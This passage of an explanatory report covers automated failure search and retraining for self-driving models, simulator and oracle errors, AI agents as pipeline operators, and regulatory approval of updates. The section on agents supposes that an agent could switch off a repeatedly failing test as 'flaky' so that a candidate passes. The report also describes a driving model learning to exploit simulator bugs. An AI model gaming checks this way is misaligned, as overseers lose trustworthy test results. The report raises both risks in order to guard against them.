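At an assumed price of $2 per machine-hour, this comes to about $5,400. Random testing makes up 93% of that cost, so rebuilding streets twice as fast would save only about 0.5%. Better sampling of rare failures or a faster simulator would save far more.

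Theocharous and colleagues used 100 of these scenarios, mixed with ordinary driving, to post-train two driving models. They tested both in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator built with a different reconstruction method, with 2,000 runs per version. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, which could be chance, although its planned paths had improved greatly in open-loop tests. The same data can therefore help one model much more than another, and open-loop tests alone would not have revealed this difference.

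SparseDrive's result also shows why a person should review conflicting test results. Its collision rate nearly halved, but on ordinary recorded driving, the average error in its planned position after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. Luo and colleagues' limit of a 10% increase would have rejected this model. It may have learned to drive safely in a way that differs from the recordings, or it may have become worse at ordinary driving, and a fixed threshold can't distinguish between the two. The improvement in collision rate may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the version with the best closed-loop performance and do not mention a separate test set for that choice.

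### When the simulator or oracle is wrong

In an automatic loop, the model may learn to exploit faults in the tests. Because the search selects runs with low scores and training favours behaviour with high scores, errors in the simulator or the oracle can affect both.

False failures become a bigger problem as the model improves, because they make up a larger share of the failures recorded. Suppose a simulator bug causes a crash in 1% of scenarios, whatever the car does, and the model fails in 5% of the others. About 17% of the recorded failures are then false. If retraining cuts the model's own failure rate to 0.1%, about 91% of the remaining failures are false. Unless the pipeline confirmed failures independently, nearly all its work would go toward the bug.

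Some simulator bugs are worse because the model can learn to avoid them. If the simulator makes cars appear suddenly beside a certain type of wall, a model may learn to brake whenever it sees such a wall. The simulated crashes would stop and the pipeline would record a successful repair, but the real car would brake near those walls for no reason.

Errors in the oracle are harder to find when it passes runs that should have failed, because passing runs never enter the queue. An oracle that checked only for collisions would have approved Luo and colleagues' LAW model, which barely moved before retraining. People should therefore also review a random sample of passing runs. If they watch 299 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passing runs should have failed, provided they would notice any errors.

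The final tests should use a simulator that played no part in the search or the training, as Theocharous and colleagues' final tests did. Even separate simulators can share simplifications, so the team also needs to compare simulated results with real driving. Xiong and colleagues recommend reporting simulated and real results separately and using real data to calibrate the simulator. Under their rules, a model under test may not change the task or the definition of success, or read hidden information about the scene. The same restriction should apply to any program that trains the model.

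GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal to amend the draft international rules for automated vehicles, which would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A pipeline could use this documentation directly to filter its training data. If a simulator treats cars as rigid bodies, for example, the pipeline could exclude anything that happens after an impact.

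### AI agents as operators

An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs, read logs and images, and decide what to try next. Training and testing on a fixed schedule do not require one, since Steffen and colleagues did both with ordinary scripts. An agent would be more useful for work that varies from case to case, such as restarting a crashed simulator, writing a new scenario or working out why a car failed to brake.

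Several 2026 studies measured parts of this work. In *F4R*, the retrained robots reached a 90% success rate, but that figure doesn't show how many of the vision-language model's diagnoses were correct. In *Bug2Scenario*, only 65 of the 180 variants written by language models clearly reproduced the original cause. Neither study measured how often an agent could take a failure through the whole loop correctly.

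A fixed program can test an agent's diagnosis by changing only the suspected cause, as the researchers did with TaxiNet's shadows, so the pipeline doesn't have to rely on the diagnosis being correct. A wrong diagnosis would then waste only some computing time.

At the rate in *Bug2Scenario*, a team would need to generate about 2.8 variants for each usable one. That is practical if a program can discard the rest, but the study relied partly on people to judge which variants were usable.

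A team could measure an agent's accuracy by planting known faults. It might mislabel some training images, put a bug in the controller or remove all night scenes from the data, then ask the agent to find the cause of the resulting failures. If the agent correctly diagnosed 59 randomly chosen faults in a row, the team could be 95% confident that its error rate on faults of that kind was below 5%. Natural failures may be harder to diagnose because they can have several causes at once, so the team should also compare the agent's diagnoses of real failures with those of engineers.

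However accurate the agent is, it shouldn't be able to edit the requirements, the oracle, the sealed test set or the audit trail. Otherwise it might make a candidate pass by weakening the test, even without intending to deceive. For example, it might conclude that a repeatedly failing test is flaky and switch it off. The agent could still report the test as faulty and let a person decide.

### Releasing a retrained model without fresh approval

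Medical regulation already has a procedure for approving some changes in advance. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

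Such a plan only partly suits a retraining loop. A manufacturer can describe its data sources, training method and merge gate in advance, but not the failures it has yet to find. A regulator could assess a plan to retrain the detector on new images from the same type of camera and release it if it passes specified tests, but a plan to fix whatever goes wrong isn't specific enough to assess. A larger uncertainty set might also fall outside the plan, because it changes the conditions the system is meant to handle.

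The rules for vehicles are less settled. In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for the first international regulation on fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation could take effect at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30.

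The regulation requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life and to show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, 2026). The drafts rely more on this system, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules. That approach could accommodate frequent retraining, since an auditor can assess a company's process once and then check that the company follows it. However, another document on GlobalAutoRegs lists system updates among the working group's topics for future discussion.

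In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further. Its presentation, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, describes an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated aim is to avoid a new approval for each model update. This is still a proposal. It resembles the FDA's approach, but regulators would assess the company's process more than a list of planned changes.

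An EU regulation on EUR-Lex calls for manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates, because an update may affect other approved functions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, has separate sections on identifying software versions and on extending an approval after a manufacturer modifies a vehicle type. A company therefore can't assume that a retrained model keeps the old model's approval just because the car's hardware is the same.

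In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal safety standards, and federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The road safety agency NHTSA is updating that guidance and will accept comments until at least July 31, 2027. Its proposed topics include safety cases, testing methods and improvements after deployment. A US company may therefore be able to release a retrained model without new federal approval, but it remains responsible for showing that the model is safe.

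Models that perform the whole driving task with a single network may be the hardest to cover with advance approval. In another October 2026 paper, Japan raised concerns that such systems are difficult to interpret, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. A manufacturer could still describe its retraining procedure to a regulator, but it would have more trouble showing in advance which parts of the car's behaviour a change would not affect.
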